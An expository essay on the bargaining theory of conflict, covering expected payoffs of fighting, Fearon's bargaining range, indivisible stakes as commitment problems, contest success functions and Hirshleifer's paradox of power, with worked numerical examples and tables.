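# When agents prefer conflict to cooperation: the ability to win and the expected payoff of fighting

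## The choice between fighting and settling

Two parties that want the same thing, such as territory or control of a market, can leave it divided as it is, agree on a new division, or fight. In the bargaining theory of war, a side fights when it expects more from fighting than from its best peaceful option. Thomas Schelling analysed disputes as bargaining problems in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in their survey *Causes of War*, credit James Fearon and Robert Powell with much of the formal theory that followed. Fearon and Powell wrote about states, but the arithmetic does not require the parties to be states, and researchers have since applied it to AI systems.

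Conflict here means a contest in which a side tries to take by force what it has not obtained by agreement. Cooperation means keeping to the status quo or to an agreed division. Two sides, A and B, dispute a stake with a total value of 1. Side A wins a fight with probability p, which measures its capability, and B wins with probability 1 − p. Fighting reduces A's payoff by c_A and B's by c_B, whoever wins. Under the status quo, A holds a share q and B holds the rest.

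Suppose A is strong, with p = 0.9, c_A = 0.1 and q = 0.85. If A fights, it has a 90% chance of winning the whole stake and otherwise gets nothing, and it loses 0.1 either way, so its expected payoff is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A already holds 0.85, so it does better by not starting a fight, even though it would very probably win.

Now suppose A is weak, with p = 0.2, c_A = 0.1 and q = 0.05. A would lose four fights in five, but its expected payoff from fighting is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, twice what it gets from the status quo, so it fights if the status quo is the only alternative.

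In both cases, a risk-neutral side (one that cares only about the average result, not how widely results vary) fights when p − c_A exceeds its best peaceful payoff. The value of p depends on the effort and resources that each side puts into the contest.

### What goes into the payoff from fighting

The quantity p − c_A is an expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Here the outcomes are winning, worth 1, and losing, worth 0, so the average is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. Subtracting the cost of fighting, c_A, gives p − c_A.

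Powell (1996) points out in *Stability and the Distribution of Power* that assuming an all-or-nothing ending to war makes little difference to the analysis. A war could instead end in any division of the territory, and a shift in power would then change the odds of each possible division. The states in his model also live with the result indefinitely and give later periods less weight than earlier ones. This discounting multiplies the payoffs from fighting now and from keeping the status quo by the same factor, so it doesn't change which is larger.

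In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) stresses that the cost term c_A measures the cost of fighting relative to what A could gain by it, not the amount of damage. A fight that would cost A $20 has c_A = 0.2 if the stake is worth $100 to A, and 0.02 if it is worth $1,000. If the stake is worth only $10, c_A is 2, and even certain victory would not make the fight worthwhile. Two states with little to win from each other therefore have high costs in this sense, even if neither expects much destruction. Powell reads the same term as a measure of resolve, because a side is more willing to use force when its cost is lower relative to the stake.

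So p and c_A describe different things about a side. Baliga and Sjöström distinguish military capabilities, which determine the likely outcome of a war, from preferences, which determine how each side evaluates that outcome. An observer who counts the weapons on both sides learns something about p but rather little about c_A.

### What reverses the choice

In either case, changing any one of the three quantities is enough to reverse the decision, even if the other two stay fixed.

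| Side A | p | c_A | q | p − c_A | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong side | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Peace |
| with a smaller share | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.80 | Fight |
| with a cheaper fight | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.86 | Fight |
| with better odds | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.86 | Fight |
| Weak side | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Fight |
| with a larger share | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Peace |
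| with a dearer fight | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.04 | Peace |
| with worse odds | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 | Peace |

Being likely to win is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for wanting to fight. A higher probability of winning, p, still makes fighting more attractive when the other quantities are held fixed.

When the status quo is the only peaceful alternative, the rule can also be written as p − q > c_A: A fights if its chance of winning, p, exceeds its present share, q, by more than the cost of fighting, c_A. The gap between p and q is 0.05 for the strong side and 0.15 for the weak side, so the weak side would tolerate up to three times the cost. If q is larger than p, A will not attack at any positive cost.

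Powell builds his account of war on this gap. He calls a state dissatisfied if it prefers fighting to the status quo, and he shows that at most one of two states can be dissatisfied at a time. If both sides are risk-neutral, this is because A is dissatisfied only if p is greater than q, and B only if q is greater than p. This assumes that the two sides agree on p. If each is optimistic about its own chances, both can be dissatisfied. When the division of benefits roughly matches the division of power, the gap is too small to cover either side's costs of fighting, so neither will use force.

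That result bears on an old argument in international relations over whether peace is safer when power is lopsided or balanced. A. F. K. Organski held that a preponderance of power favours peace, since the stronger side need not fight to get its way and the weaker side "would be plainly foolish to attempt battle for what it wants". Powell replies that this reasoning holds the demand fixed. As one side grows stronger, its rival becomes more willing to accept any given demand, but the stronger side also demands more, which the rival may resist. To tell which effect is bigger, one has to know what the weaker side has now and what the stronger side is asking for, as well as how much stronger it is.

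### Preferring conflict to what?

Saying that a side "prefers to fight" is incomplete without the alternative, and writers on war have often left it out. A side may prefer fighting to the status quo, to a particular offer, or to every feasible agreement, which is a far stronger claim.

The weak side in the example prefers fighting, worth 0.1, to the status quo, worth 0.05. It would still fight if B offered to raise its share to 0.08, but it would accept 0.12. If c_B is also 0.1, B expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war and keeps 0.88 by conceding 0.12, so it has good reason to make such an offer. In Powell's model, when each side knows the other's payoffs, the satisfied side offers exactly enough to make its rival indifferent between accepting and fighting, which here is 0.1, and the rival accepts. So although the weak side would rather fight than keep a share of 0.05, it fights only if B will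 not or cannot offer it at least 0.1.

A side can also prefer the status quo to fighting and yet prefer fighting to an offer. A, the strong side, prefers its 0.85 under the status quo to the 0.8 it expects from fighting. If B demands a revision that would leave A with 0.75, A does better by attacking. B may make such a demand even though its own chance of winning is one in ten, because a weak party can move first and ensure that it would suffer by retreating. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of a country that sends soldiers into contested territory to create a fait accompli, which leaves its opponent to choose between giving way and going to war.

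Taken literally, the claim that one side prefers fighting to every feasible agreement is almost never true, because A would always rather receive the entire stake without fighting. People usually mean that no agreement exists that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon calls this deadlock and argues that scholars have wrongly assumed rational states can easily end up in it. Deadlock can arise if the stake cannot be divided. Suppose that only one of two claimants can have a throne, that each has an even chance of winning a war that costs each of them 0.1, and that neither compensation nor a lottery is possible. Each claimant expects 0.4 from fighting and nothing from yielding, so neither yields. Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that many disputes are like this by nature, since the sides can usually create intermediate settlements by using money, making concessions on other issues or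 taking turns.

Much of the confusion comes from assuming that states are deadlocked because they dislike the status quo. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argued in *The War Trap* (1981) that war can be rational when both sides expect more from fighting than from remaining at peace. Kenneth Waltz had earlier written, less formally, that a state will use force if it values its goals more than the pleasures of peace. Fearon objects that both formulations leave out the possibility that the two states could have agreed on something else. Powell showed that if risk-neutral sides agree on the odds and are dividing a fixed stake, they cannot both prefer war to the status quo. Bueno de Mesquita's condition therefore requires some disagreement about p or some taste for risk.

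An attack is weak evidence about the attacker's preferences. It suggests that the attacker expected more from fighting than from the terms it thought it could get, but the attacker might still have accepted better terms.

### Why a costly fight needs explaining

So far A has compared two payoffs as if B's behaviour were fixed. In most disputes, though, each side's best choice depends on what the other does. The standard tool for analysing such cases is the Nash equilibrium, which Nash (1951) defined in *Non-Cooperative Games*. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can get a higher payoff by changing only their own strategy.

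An equilibrium can be Pareto inefficient, meaning that some other feasible outcome would make at least one party better off and no party worse off. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff to a lone defector, R to each player if both cooperate, P to each if both defect, and S to a lone cooperator. The second example in Nash's paper is a game of this type, with payoffs of 10, 1, −1 and −10, though he said little about it.

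Suppose that A and B are equally strong and each hold half the stake, and that fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Suppose also that a side that attacks while the other waits raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

| | B waits | B attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A waits | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.6 |
| A attacks | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Attacking is better for A in both columns and for B in both rows, so both attack and each gets 0.4 instead of the 0.5 it would get if both waited. In Baliga and Sjöström's version of these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma for risk-neutral sides only when striking first raises the chance of winning (by 0.2 here) more than fighting reduces each side's payoff (by 0.1). Without any first-strike advantage, every cell except mutual waiting is worth 0.4 to each side, so neither gains by attacking a peaceful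 neighbour, and the conflict is not a prisoner's dilemma.

Even where the prisoner's dilemma fits a dispute, it leaves out bargaining. Nash's theory assumes that the players act independently, without communicating or collaborating. If A and B could talk beforehand and sign a binding treaty, they would agree to wait. The game shows how rational players can reach an outcome that both dislike, but it does so by assuming that they can't make such an agreement. To explain a real dispute, we need to know why the two sides didn't make one.

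Fearon illustrates the problem with two people bargaining over $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the $100. Each therefore expects $50 − $20 = $30 from fighting, and the fight destroys $40 in total. An even split would give each person $50.

War is wasteful whatever the odds and however much either side hopes to win, because both sides would have been better off agreeing to the final division without fighting. Fearon calls this ex post inefficiency, and he allows an exception only for parties that enjoy fighting for its own sake. It undercuts a distinction that many historians draw between unwanted wars, which are supposed to be puzzling, and wanted wars, which leaders enter as worthwhile gambles despite the losses and which are supposed to need no explanation. Even when a war is a worthwhile gamble compared with the status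 quo, fighting is a worse way to reach its result than agreement.

Both sides can foresee the costs before the fighting starts, so both have a reason to look for a way to avoid them. This does not yet prove that they could have found a deal in advance. The eventual loser will not hand over the whole stake beforehand, because at that point it still has some chance of winning. We need a further argument about the range of possible settlements to establish whether there is always some division that both sides prefer to the gamble of fighting.

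Waltz explained war by the lack of any authority above states: "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it". Fearon grants that nothing stops a state from using force, but asks why it would want to, when fighting brings losses to both sides whoever wins and so gives both a reason to settle. Some answers drop the assumption that leaders are rational, or that those who order a war also suffer its losses. An explanation that keeps both assumptions has to identify what prevented the two sides from settling.

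## The range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting

A settlement that gives A a share x leaves B with 1 − x. A prefers the settlement to a fight if x is greater than what it expects from fighting, p − c_A. B wins a fight with probability 1 − p and pays c_B, so it prefers the settlement if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_B. Rearranging B's condition gives x < p + c_B. Both sides therefore prefer the settlement whenever

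p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, so it exists whenever fighting is costly. The division x = p always lies inside it and gives each side a share equal to its chance of winning, without the cost of fighting.

The width of the range, c_A + c_B, is also the amount that a fight would waste. The two sides' expected payoffs from fighting add up to 1 − c_A − c_B, while peaceful shares add up to 1. An agreement can therefore give each side what it expected from fighting and still leave c_A + c_B to divide between them.

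In the earlier example where A is the weak side, with p = 0.2 and costs of 0.1 on each side, both sides prefer a settlement that gives A between 0.1 and 0.3 to fighting. A would rather fight than keep its present share of 0.05, but a settlement at 0.2 gives A 0.2 instead of the 0.1 it expects from war, and gives B 0.8 instead of 0.7. When A is the strong side, with p = 0.9 and the same costs, the range is 0.8 to 1. A's present share of 0.85 is within that range, so neither side gains by fighting. In Fearon's dispute over $100, each person expects $30 from a fight, so both do better with any whole-dollar split that gives each at least $31.

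The derivation applies beyond war because it requires only that one party can impose an alternative to agreement on the other. Economists call this alternative an outside option. Powell (1996), a more technical paper on the same bargaining model, gives several peaceful examples. A party to a contract with an arbitration clause can force the dispute into binding arbitration. A party in a two-party coalition can leave the government and trigger an election. In 23 American states, an interest group that gives up on the legislature can try a popular initiative.

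### What the result assumes

Fearon's proof assumes that there is a true probability that A would win and that both sides know that one exists, though they need not agree on its value. If A puts its own chance of winning at p and B puts its own at r, the range they perceive has a width of c_A + c_B − (p + r − 1). Optimism on both sides narrows this range, and if p + r exceeds 1 by more than the combined costs, neither side sees a division that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that rational sides would know that their estimates can't both be right, and so would know that a range exists even if they can't tell where it is.

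The sides must also be risk-neutral or risk-averse. Suppose getting nothing has a utility of 0 and getting the whole stake has a utility of 1. For a risk-averse side, early units of the stake add more utility than later ones, so a certain share x is worth at least x, while the gamble of war is still worth p minus the cost. A risk-averse side will therefore accept every settlement that a risk-neutral side would, as well as some smaller shares, but a side that likes gambling may refuse all of these settlements.

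Finally, the stake must be divisible, so that some feasible settlement falls inside the range. The size of the stake can also limit the range. With p = 0.95 and costs of 0.1 each, the formula gives a range from 0.85 to 1.05, but A cannot receive more than the whole stake, which is 1. Unless B can add a payment from elsewhere, the usable range runs only from 0.85 to 1. It does not disappear, because x = p is still available.

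Powell points out further limits of his model that also apply here. It has only two sides, the balance of power does not change over time, and a side that gains territory does not become stronger by holding it. Gallop (2016) extends the bargaining model to disputes among more than two actors. The two inequalities above do not cover such disputes, where a division that satisfies one pair may give a third party a reason to fight.

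### When fighting destroys part of the stake

So far, fighting has reduced each side's payoff by a fixed amount. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* instead assumes that fighting destroys a fraction d of the disputed territory, so the winner takes only 1 − d. A then expects p(1 − d) from fighting and accepts any larger share. B expects (1 − p)(1 − d) and accepts any division that leaves A less than 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting therefore has width d.

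Suppose that A has a 70% chance of winning and that a war would ruin a fifth of the territory. A expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the territory from fighting, and B expects 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Both prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.56 and 0.76 to fighting, a range of width 0.2.

| A's chance of winning, p | Range with fixed costs of 0.1 each | Range when fighting destroys a fifth of the stake |
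| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.16 to 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.56 to 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.72 to 0.92 |

In both columns a higher p moves the range towards A without narrowing it. A stronger A can insist on better terms, but there are as many settlements that both sides prefer to fighting as there were before. (With fixed costs this holds until the range runs into the end of the stake.)

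The two versions differ in how the losses from fighting are divided. When fighting destroys part of the prize, the side more likely to win expects to lose more. At p = 0.9 and d = 0.2, A's expected loss is 0.18 and B's is 0.02. A strong side therefore has to settle for less than it could demand if both sides lost the same fixed amount, and most of the range lies below p.

Powell uses this version to show an implication that he thinks scholars have underrated. Suppose that A holds only 0.1 of the territory in the example above. To prevent an attack, B must raise A's share to 0.56, giving up almost half of the territory. B still keeps 0.44, compared with the 0.24 it expects from war. The difference is d, however large the concession, because when A accepts terms worth no more to it than fighting, B keeps everything that the war would have destroyed.

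A side that knows its opponent's payoffs should therefore always prefer appeasement to war, and Powell doubts that this fits the outbreak of the Second World War. Britain was uncertain about Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, the British government became more confident about what it was facing and less willing to make concessions. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the prime minister that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". If uncertainty had been the only obstacle, learning more about Hitler should have made a settlement easier. This case is still consistent with the theorem if a settlement better than war was possible in principle but Britain could not rely on Hitler to keep it.

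### Power and the status quo

The width of the range doesn't depend on p, so the balance of power may not affect the risk of war, and in one of Fearon's models it doesn't. A makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand for a share x without knowing B's cost of fighting, and B fights if that cost is less than x − p. When p rises, A raises its demand by the same amount, so x − p and the probability that B fights stay the same, at least until A is demanding the whole stake.

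Powell gets a different answer because in his model either side can refuse an offer and keep what it has, so the outcome depends on A's share of the status quo, q. Neither side will fight to overturn the status quo if q lies within the bargaining range, between p − c_A and p + c_B. As A becomes stronger, the range moves up, and q can end up below it if A's share does not rise too. A is then willing to fight unless B makes a concession. B will offer just enough to prevent war if it knows exactly how much is needed, but it may offer too little if it has to guess.

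Powell works out a case in which both sides are risk-neutral and each thinks the other's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If they are evenly matched (p = 0.5) but A holds only 0.3, A prefers fighting to its present share when c_A is below 0.2, which has a probability of 20%. If B's cost is below 0.6, B does best to offer nothing more and run that risk. If B's cost is higher, it offers A a larger share to reduce the risk, and at a cost of 1 it offers enough to remove it. Averaged over B's possible costs, the chance of war is 16%.

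The chance of war in this case is |p − q| − |p − q|² when the gap |p − q| is at most one half, and 25% when the gap is larger.

| A's chance of winning, p | Chance of war if A holds 0.3 | Chance of war if A holds 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 24% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 24% |

An even balance of power is safest only if the sides also hold equal shares. When A holds a 0.3 share, the safest balance is one in which A would win three fights in ten. This contradicts both sides of the long-standing debate over whether balanced or lopsided power is safer. It is closer to the view of Robert Gilpin, who attributed hegemonic wars to a growing disparity between the distribution of power and the order the dominant state had imposed after its last victory.

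The 25% ceiling depends on the assumption that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it is not an estimate of how often states fight. The risk of fighting is lowest when the division of benefits matches the division of power, and this finding holds more generally, for any beliefs about costs, as long as both sides are risk-neutral or risk-averse.

The effect of the status quo, q, on the likelihood of war depends on the rules of bargaining. Powell interprets Fearon's ultimatum as a military fait accompli, which replaces the old status quo and leaves the other side to accept the new one or fight. His own model has no faits accomplis, since any attempt to change the status quo by force leads directly to war. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman had found that dissatisfaction with the status quo was unrelated to the likelihood of war, but in the version of their model that produced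 this result, domestic politics fixes each state's demand in advance, so a state cannot ask for less to reduce the risk. Whether q matters in a particular dispute therefore depends on whether the parties can return to it after a refusal and whether they can adjust their demands.

### Stakes that cannot be divided

An indivisible stake, such as the throne with two claimants, seems to be an exception to Fearon's theorem only when war would do the claimants little enough harm that neither would rather yield. If the odds are even and war would do each claimant harm equal to 0.1 of the throne's value, both prefer any division that gives each between 0.4 and 0.6 to fighting, but the only possible settlements give a claimant 0 or 1. If the harm to each were more than 0.5, those settlements would fall within the range, and either claimant would rather yield than fight.

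Fearon doubts that such disputes are common, and cites cases in which rulers traded territory. Before the age of nationalism, princes bought, sold and partitioned land. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. If a prize must go to one party, the parties can draw lots for it. Fearon gives the example of Mafia bosses who apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families and so avoided internal wars.

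Fearon also gives a case where such devices would not have worked. The immediate dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince should take the Spanish throne. The candidates could in theory have taken turns, perhaps with three years for the Habsburg and one for the Hohenzollern, but alternating kings would have broken so many conventions that no one at home would have accepted it. Fearon concludes that domestic politics made the throne indivisible, rather than any physical obstacle to sharing it.

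Other scholars give indivisibility a larger role. Ron Hassner argues that disputes over sacred places are harder to settle because people often see these places as inherently indivisible. Stacie Goddard argues that territory comes to seem indivisible because of how the parties justify their claims while they bargain. Monica Toft explains ethnic violence in similar terms. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2023) still list indivisible goods as one of three rationalist causes of war, alongside uncertainty about costs and shifting power.

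Powell rejects indivisibility as a separate cause of war. He treats war over an indivisible prize as a lottery that A wins with probability p, with fighting reducing the prize's value by a fraction d. The sides could instead hold a lottery with the same odds and no fighting, which would raise A's expected payoff from p(1 − d) to p and B's from (1 − p)(1 − d) to 1 − p. For the two claimants, a coin toss is worth 0.5 to each, while war is worth 0.4. The argument also applies to more complicated conflicts, because each side still has some overall chance of ending up with the prize, and both would do better with the same chances and no damage. It holds even for sides that enjoy taking risks, because a peaceful lottery can offer the same gamble as war without the damage.

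After the toss, the losing claimant has nothing but can still expect 0.4 from a war, so it has reason to ignore the result. The winner can foresee this. Powell compares the problem to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the expense of a trial only if the loser can't refuse the award or go to court anyway. He concludes that the apparent indivisibility problem is a commitment problem, because both claimants prefer the lottery to war but neither can commit to accepting defeat.

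Side payments can have the same problem. A claimant who takes a lump sum to give up the throne can keep the money and fight for the throne later. Annual payments are safer if they stop when the recipient attacks, but the recipient must then trust the new king to keep paying.

Powell's logic seems right, and Fearon had already mentioned randomisation as a way of dividing such prizes. But reclassifying the problem doesn't make it less common. If believers regard a coin toss over a holy site as sacrilege, their leaders cannot carry out the result even if they personally prefer it to war. Hassner's and Goddard's work then helps explain why some bargains are so hard to enforce.

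### Why Fearon found older explanations incomplete

Fearon uses the bargaining range to test explanations of war between rational states. He argues that several familiar explanations do not address why the two sides didn't reach a settlement within that range.

Fearon's objection to Waltz's argument from anarchy applies equally to the usual account of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less secure. Suppose A builds up its army and B, alarmed, attacks. If A foresaw the attack and armed anyway, the story implies that no settlement was better than war for both, which the theorem rules out under its assumptions. If A did not foresee the attack, it miscalculated, and one still has to explain why B's warnings or further bargaining didn't correct the mistake. For Fearon, anarchy helps explain war only where the lack of an enforcer prevents a specific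 agreement that both sides want.

A numerical example of the range illustrates Fearon's objection to Bueno de Mesquita. If two evenly matched sides each have a cost of fighting of 0.1, each has a positive expected payoff from war, 0.4, yet both would prefer any division that gives each side between 0.4 and 0.6. James Morrow introduced the bargaining range in 1985 while generalising Bueno de Mesquita's expected-utility theory. Fearon finds that other formal versions of the theory tend to make restrictive assumptions that avoid the question of bargaining. He also rejects the claim that a declining state attacks simply because its rival is growing, since the rival, while still weak, could offer concessions to avoid an attack.

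Miscalculation comes closer to explaining why they fight, because it can keep both sides from seeing the settlements they would prefer to fighting. Geoffrey Blainey argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". If both people in the $100 dispute are certain of winning a fight that costs them $20 each, both hold out for at least $80 and no split can satisfy them. But Blainey attributed such optimism largely to moods that have no basis in fact, and Fearon wanted to know how rational leaders could disagree.

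Fearon draws on John Harsanyi's argument that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. If they disagree about p, the probability that one side wins, each must know something that the other doesn't. Since both lose by fighting, both have a reason to share what they know. Ignorance alone therefore can't explain war unless something stops the sides from sharing their information or believing what they hear. Fearon argues that a side can get better terms by exaggerating its strength or its willingness to fight, which gives its opponent good reason to doubt even a truthful warning.

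## How effort and resources decide who wins

So far the chance of winning, p, has been a fixed number. In most contests it depends partly on how much each side chooses to spend on things like troops, lawyers or campaign advertising. Spending more improves a side's odds but raises its cost of fighting. Economists analyse this trade-off with a contest success function, a formula that calculates each side's chance of winning from both sides' efforts.

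Let x be A's effort and y be B's. (In the previous section, x was A's share in a settlement.) The most common formula is the ratio form, which Gordon Tullock introduced to study lobbying:

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The exponent m measures how decisive effort is. If both sides exert equal effort, each has an even chance of winning for any m. If A exerts twice as much effort as B, A's chance of winning is 59% when m is 0.5, 67% when m is 1, 80% when m is 2 and 94% when m is 4. As m grows without limit, the formula approaches an auction in which the higher bidder always wins but both bidders pay their bids.

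Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, objects to one implication of the ratio form. A side that spends nothing loses everything if its opponent spends any amount at all. In practice a country that surrenders often keeps something, because finding and extracting all the spoils is costly for the victor. He proposes a second formula, the difference or logistic form, in which k plays the role of m:

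p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here the odds depend on the gap between the two efforts, whereas in the ratio form they depend on the proportion between them.

| A's effort | B's effort | A's chance, ratio form, m = 1 | A's chance, ratio form, m = 4 | A's chance, difference form, k = 0.04 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 10 | 67% | 94% | 60% |
| 110 | 100 | 52% | 59% | 60% |
| 200 | 100 | 67% | 94% | 98% |
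| 0 | 20 | 0% | 0% | 31% |
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The forms also differ in where extra effort helps most. In the difference form, an extra unit of effort adds most to A's chance of winning when the two sides' efforts are equal. Hirshleifer thinks this fits battle, where a side gains a great deal by going from slightly smaller to slightly larger than its enemy. In the ratio form, extra effort has diminishing returns from the start if m is 1 or less. If m is 4, an extra unit helps A most when its effort is about 88% of B's.

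Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to suit fighting on an open battlefield with full information, and the difference form to suit conflicts with refuges, poor information or a tired victor. This is his judgement, which he does not test. The choice of form matters because it changes the prediction of whether both sides will fight at all.

### How much each side spends

Suppose that A values the prize at 100 and B values it at 50, that m is 1, and that a unit of effort costs 1. A's expected payoff is 100x/(x + y) − x. One more unit of effort raises A's chance of winning by about y/(x + y)², so A keeps spending until

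100y / (x + y)² = 1.

B values the prize at half as much, so it stops when

50x / (x + y)² = 1.

Both left-hand sides equal 1, so 100y = 50x, which means x = 2y. Substituting this into the first equation gives 100y/(9y²) = 1, so the Nash equilibrium is x = 22.2 and y = 11.1.

| | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the prize | 100 | 50 |
| Effort | 22.2 | 11.1 |
| Chance of winning | 2/3 | 1/3 |
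| Expected winnings | 66.7 | 16.7 |
| Net payoff | 44.4 | 5.6 |

If A doubled its effort to 44.4 and B stayed at 11.1, A's chance of winning would rise to 80%, but its net payoff would fall from 44.4 to 35.6. A side that put in as much effort as it took to win would therefore do worse than one that stopped earlier.

To return to the notation in which the stake is worth 1, divide each side's effort by the value that it puts on the prize. That gives c_A = 22.2/100 and c_B = 11.1/50, which are both 0.22. B spends half as much as A, but it gives up the same fraction of what the prize is worth to it. (Both sides would prefer any peaceful division that gives A between 44% and 89% of the prize.)

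Together the two sides spend 33.3, a third of the prize's value to A and two thirds of its value to B. If both valued the prize at 100, each would spend 25, or half the prize in total. More contestants use up more of the prize. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) sets out the standard solution, in which each of n equal contestants spends (n − 1)/n² of the prize, so four of them together spend 75% of it. More decisive contests are also more wasteful. Two equal sides each spend m/4 of the prize for values of m up to 2, and at m = 2 they spend all of it and expect to gain nothing.

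If A spends x, B's best reply is to spend √(50x) − x. B therefore spends more as A's effort rises to 12.5, then less as it rises further, and nothing when A spends 50. As a result, unequal contests tend to be less wasteful. If both sides valued the prize at 75, keeping the sum of their valuations the same, they would spend a total of 37.5 instead of 33.3. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, calls this the discouragement effect and reports support for it in several kinds of laboratory contest.

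A may also have an advantage because it fights better. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* represent this by multiplying A's effort by a factor λ in the ratio form. Suppose both sides value the prize at 100 and λ is 2, so that each unit of A's effort counts double. Both sides then spend 22.2, and the net payoffs are 44.4 for A and 11.1 for B. A wins two times in three, as it did in the earlier example, where it fought no better than B but valued the prize twice as much. An observer who knew only A's chance of winning could not tell whether A was more skilled or more motivated, but could find out by comparing what the two sides spent.

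### When a side spends nothing

In the ratio form, both sides spend something in any equilibrium. If neither spent anything and they shared the prize equally, either could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 100% by spending a tiny amount. If only one side spent something, it could always spend a little less and still be certain to win.

Both outcomes occur in real disputes, but the ratio form excludes them, which Hirshleifer considers a crucial flaw. The difference form allows both. If k is 0.04 and B spends nothing, A's first unit of effort raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. If the prize is worth 100, that unit gains A about 1 and costs 1, so A has no reason to start. The same is true for B, so neither side spends anything and each gets 50. Neither side would spend on a smaller prize either, but for a larger one the first unit is worth more than it costs, so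 peace breaks down.

One side submits if the other values the prize much more. In Hirshleifer's second example, k is still 0.04, A values the prize at 400 and B values it at 100. A spends 65.8 and B spends nothing. B still has a 6.7% chance of winning, which is worth 6.7 to it. If B matched A's effort, it would win half the time, but it would spend 65.8 for an expected prize of 50. When the two valuations are closer together but still high enough to make some effort worthwhile, neither peace nor submission is stable, and at least one side chooses its effort at random.

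Hirshleifer's examples assume that each unit of effort costs the same as the last. He points out that if each unit costs more than the last, the difference form can also have an equilibrium in which unequal sides both fight. But the two forms still differ in how much an attacker gains from a small effort against an opponent that makes none, and whether two sides can leave each other alone without an agreement depends on that gain.

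### The paradox of power

In the examples so far, the prize came from outside and each side had enough resources for the effort it wanted to make. In many conflicts, the sides fight over what they themselves produce, and any resources they put into fighting reduce the amount available to the winner. Hirshleifer (1991) uses a model of this kind in *The Paradox of Power* to explain why poorer or smaller combatants often gain on richer ones, even though one would expect the strong to grow stronger. He argues that the poorer side has reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting.

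In a simple version, A has resources R_A and B has R_B, and each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Each unit put into production makes one unit of output, so total output is R_A + R_B − x − y, where x and y are the amounts A and B put into fighting. A gets a share p of this output, given by the ratio form, and B gets the rest.

If A moves one more unit from production to fighting, its share of the output rises by mp(1 − p)/x. It also loses its share, p, of the unit that it no longer produces. A stops when the gain equals the loss, which happens when

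x = m(1 − p) × output.

By the same reasoning, B stops when

y = mp × output.

If A fought harder than B, p would be above one half, and these two equations would then make y larger than x. This is a contradiction, and the reverse case fails in the same way. The two sides must therefore make the same effort:

x = y = m(R_A + R_B) / (2(m + 1)).

Only the total resources appear in this formula, so it makes no difference who owns them, as long as each side has enough for the effort. Both sides are fighting over the same output, so another unit of fighting effort is worth as much to the poor side as to the rich one.

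Suppose A has resources of 140, B has 60 and m is 1. Each side spends 200/4 = 50 on fighting, which is 36% of A's resources and 83% of B's. A produces 90 units of output with the rest, and B produces 10. They divide the 100 units and each end with 50, even though A began with more than twice as much as B.

The paradox concerns relative position. If neither had fought and each had kept what it produced, A would have had 140 units and B 60. Fighting used up half of that combined total and left each with 50. B caught up with A but still lost 10 units, while A lost 90.

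The result fails if effort is decisive enough. With m = 4, the formula calls for each side to spend 80 on fighting, and B has only 60. B puts everything it has into fighting and still cannot match A, which does best by spending 75. In general, the poorer side B runs out of resources when

R_B < m(R_A + R_B) / (2(m + 1)),

or, equivalently, when R_A/R_B is greater than (m + 2)/m. If m is 1, A must be more than three times as rich as B for this to happen. If m is 4, it need only be more than one and a half times as rich. With resources of 140 and 60, B runs out once m exceeds 1.5.

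| Decisiveness, m | A's fighting effort | B's fighting effort | Output left to divide | A's income | B's income | A's income ÷ B's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 66 | 60 | 74 | 41 | 33 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 75 | 60 | 65 | 46 | 19 | 2.5 |

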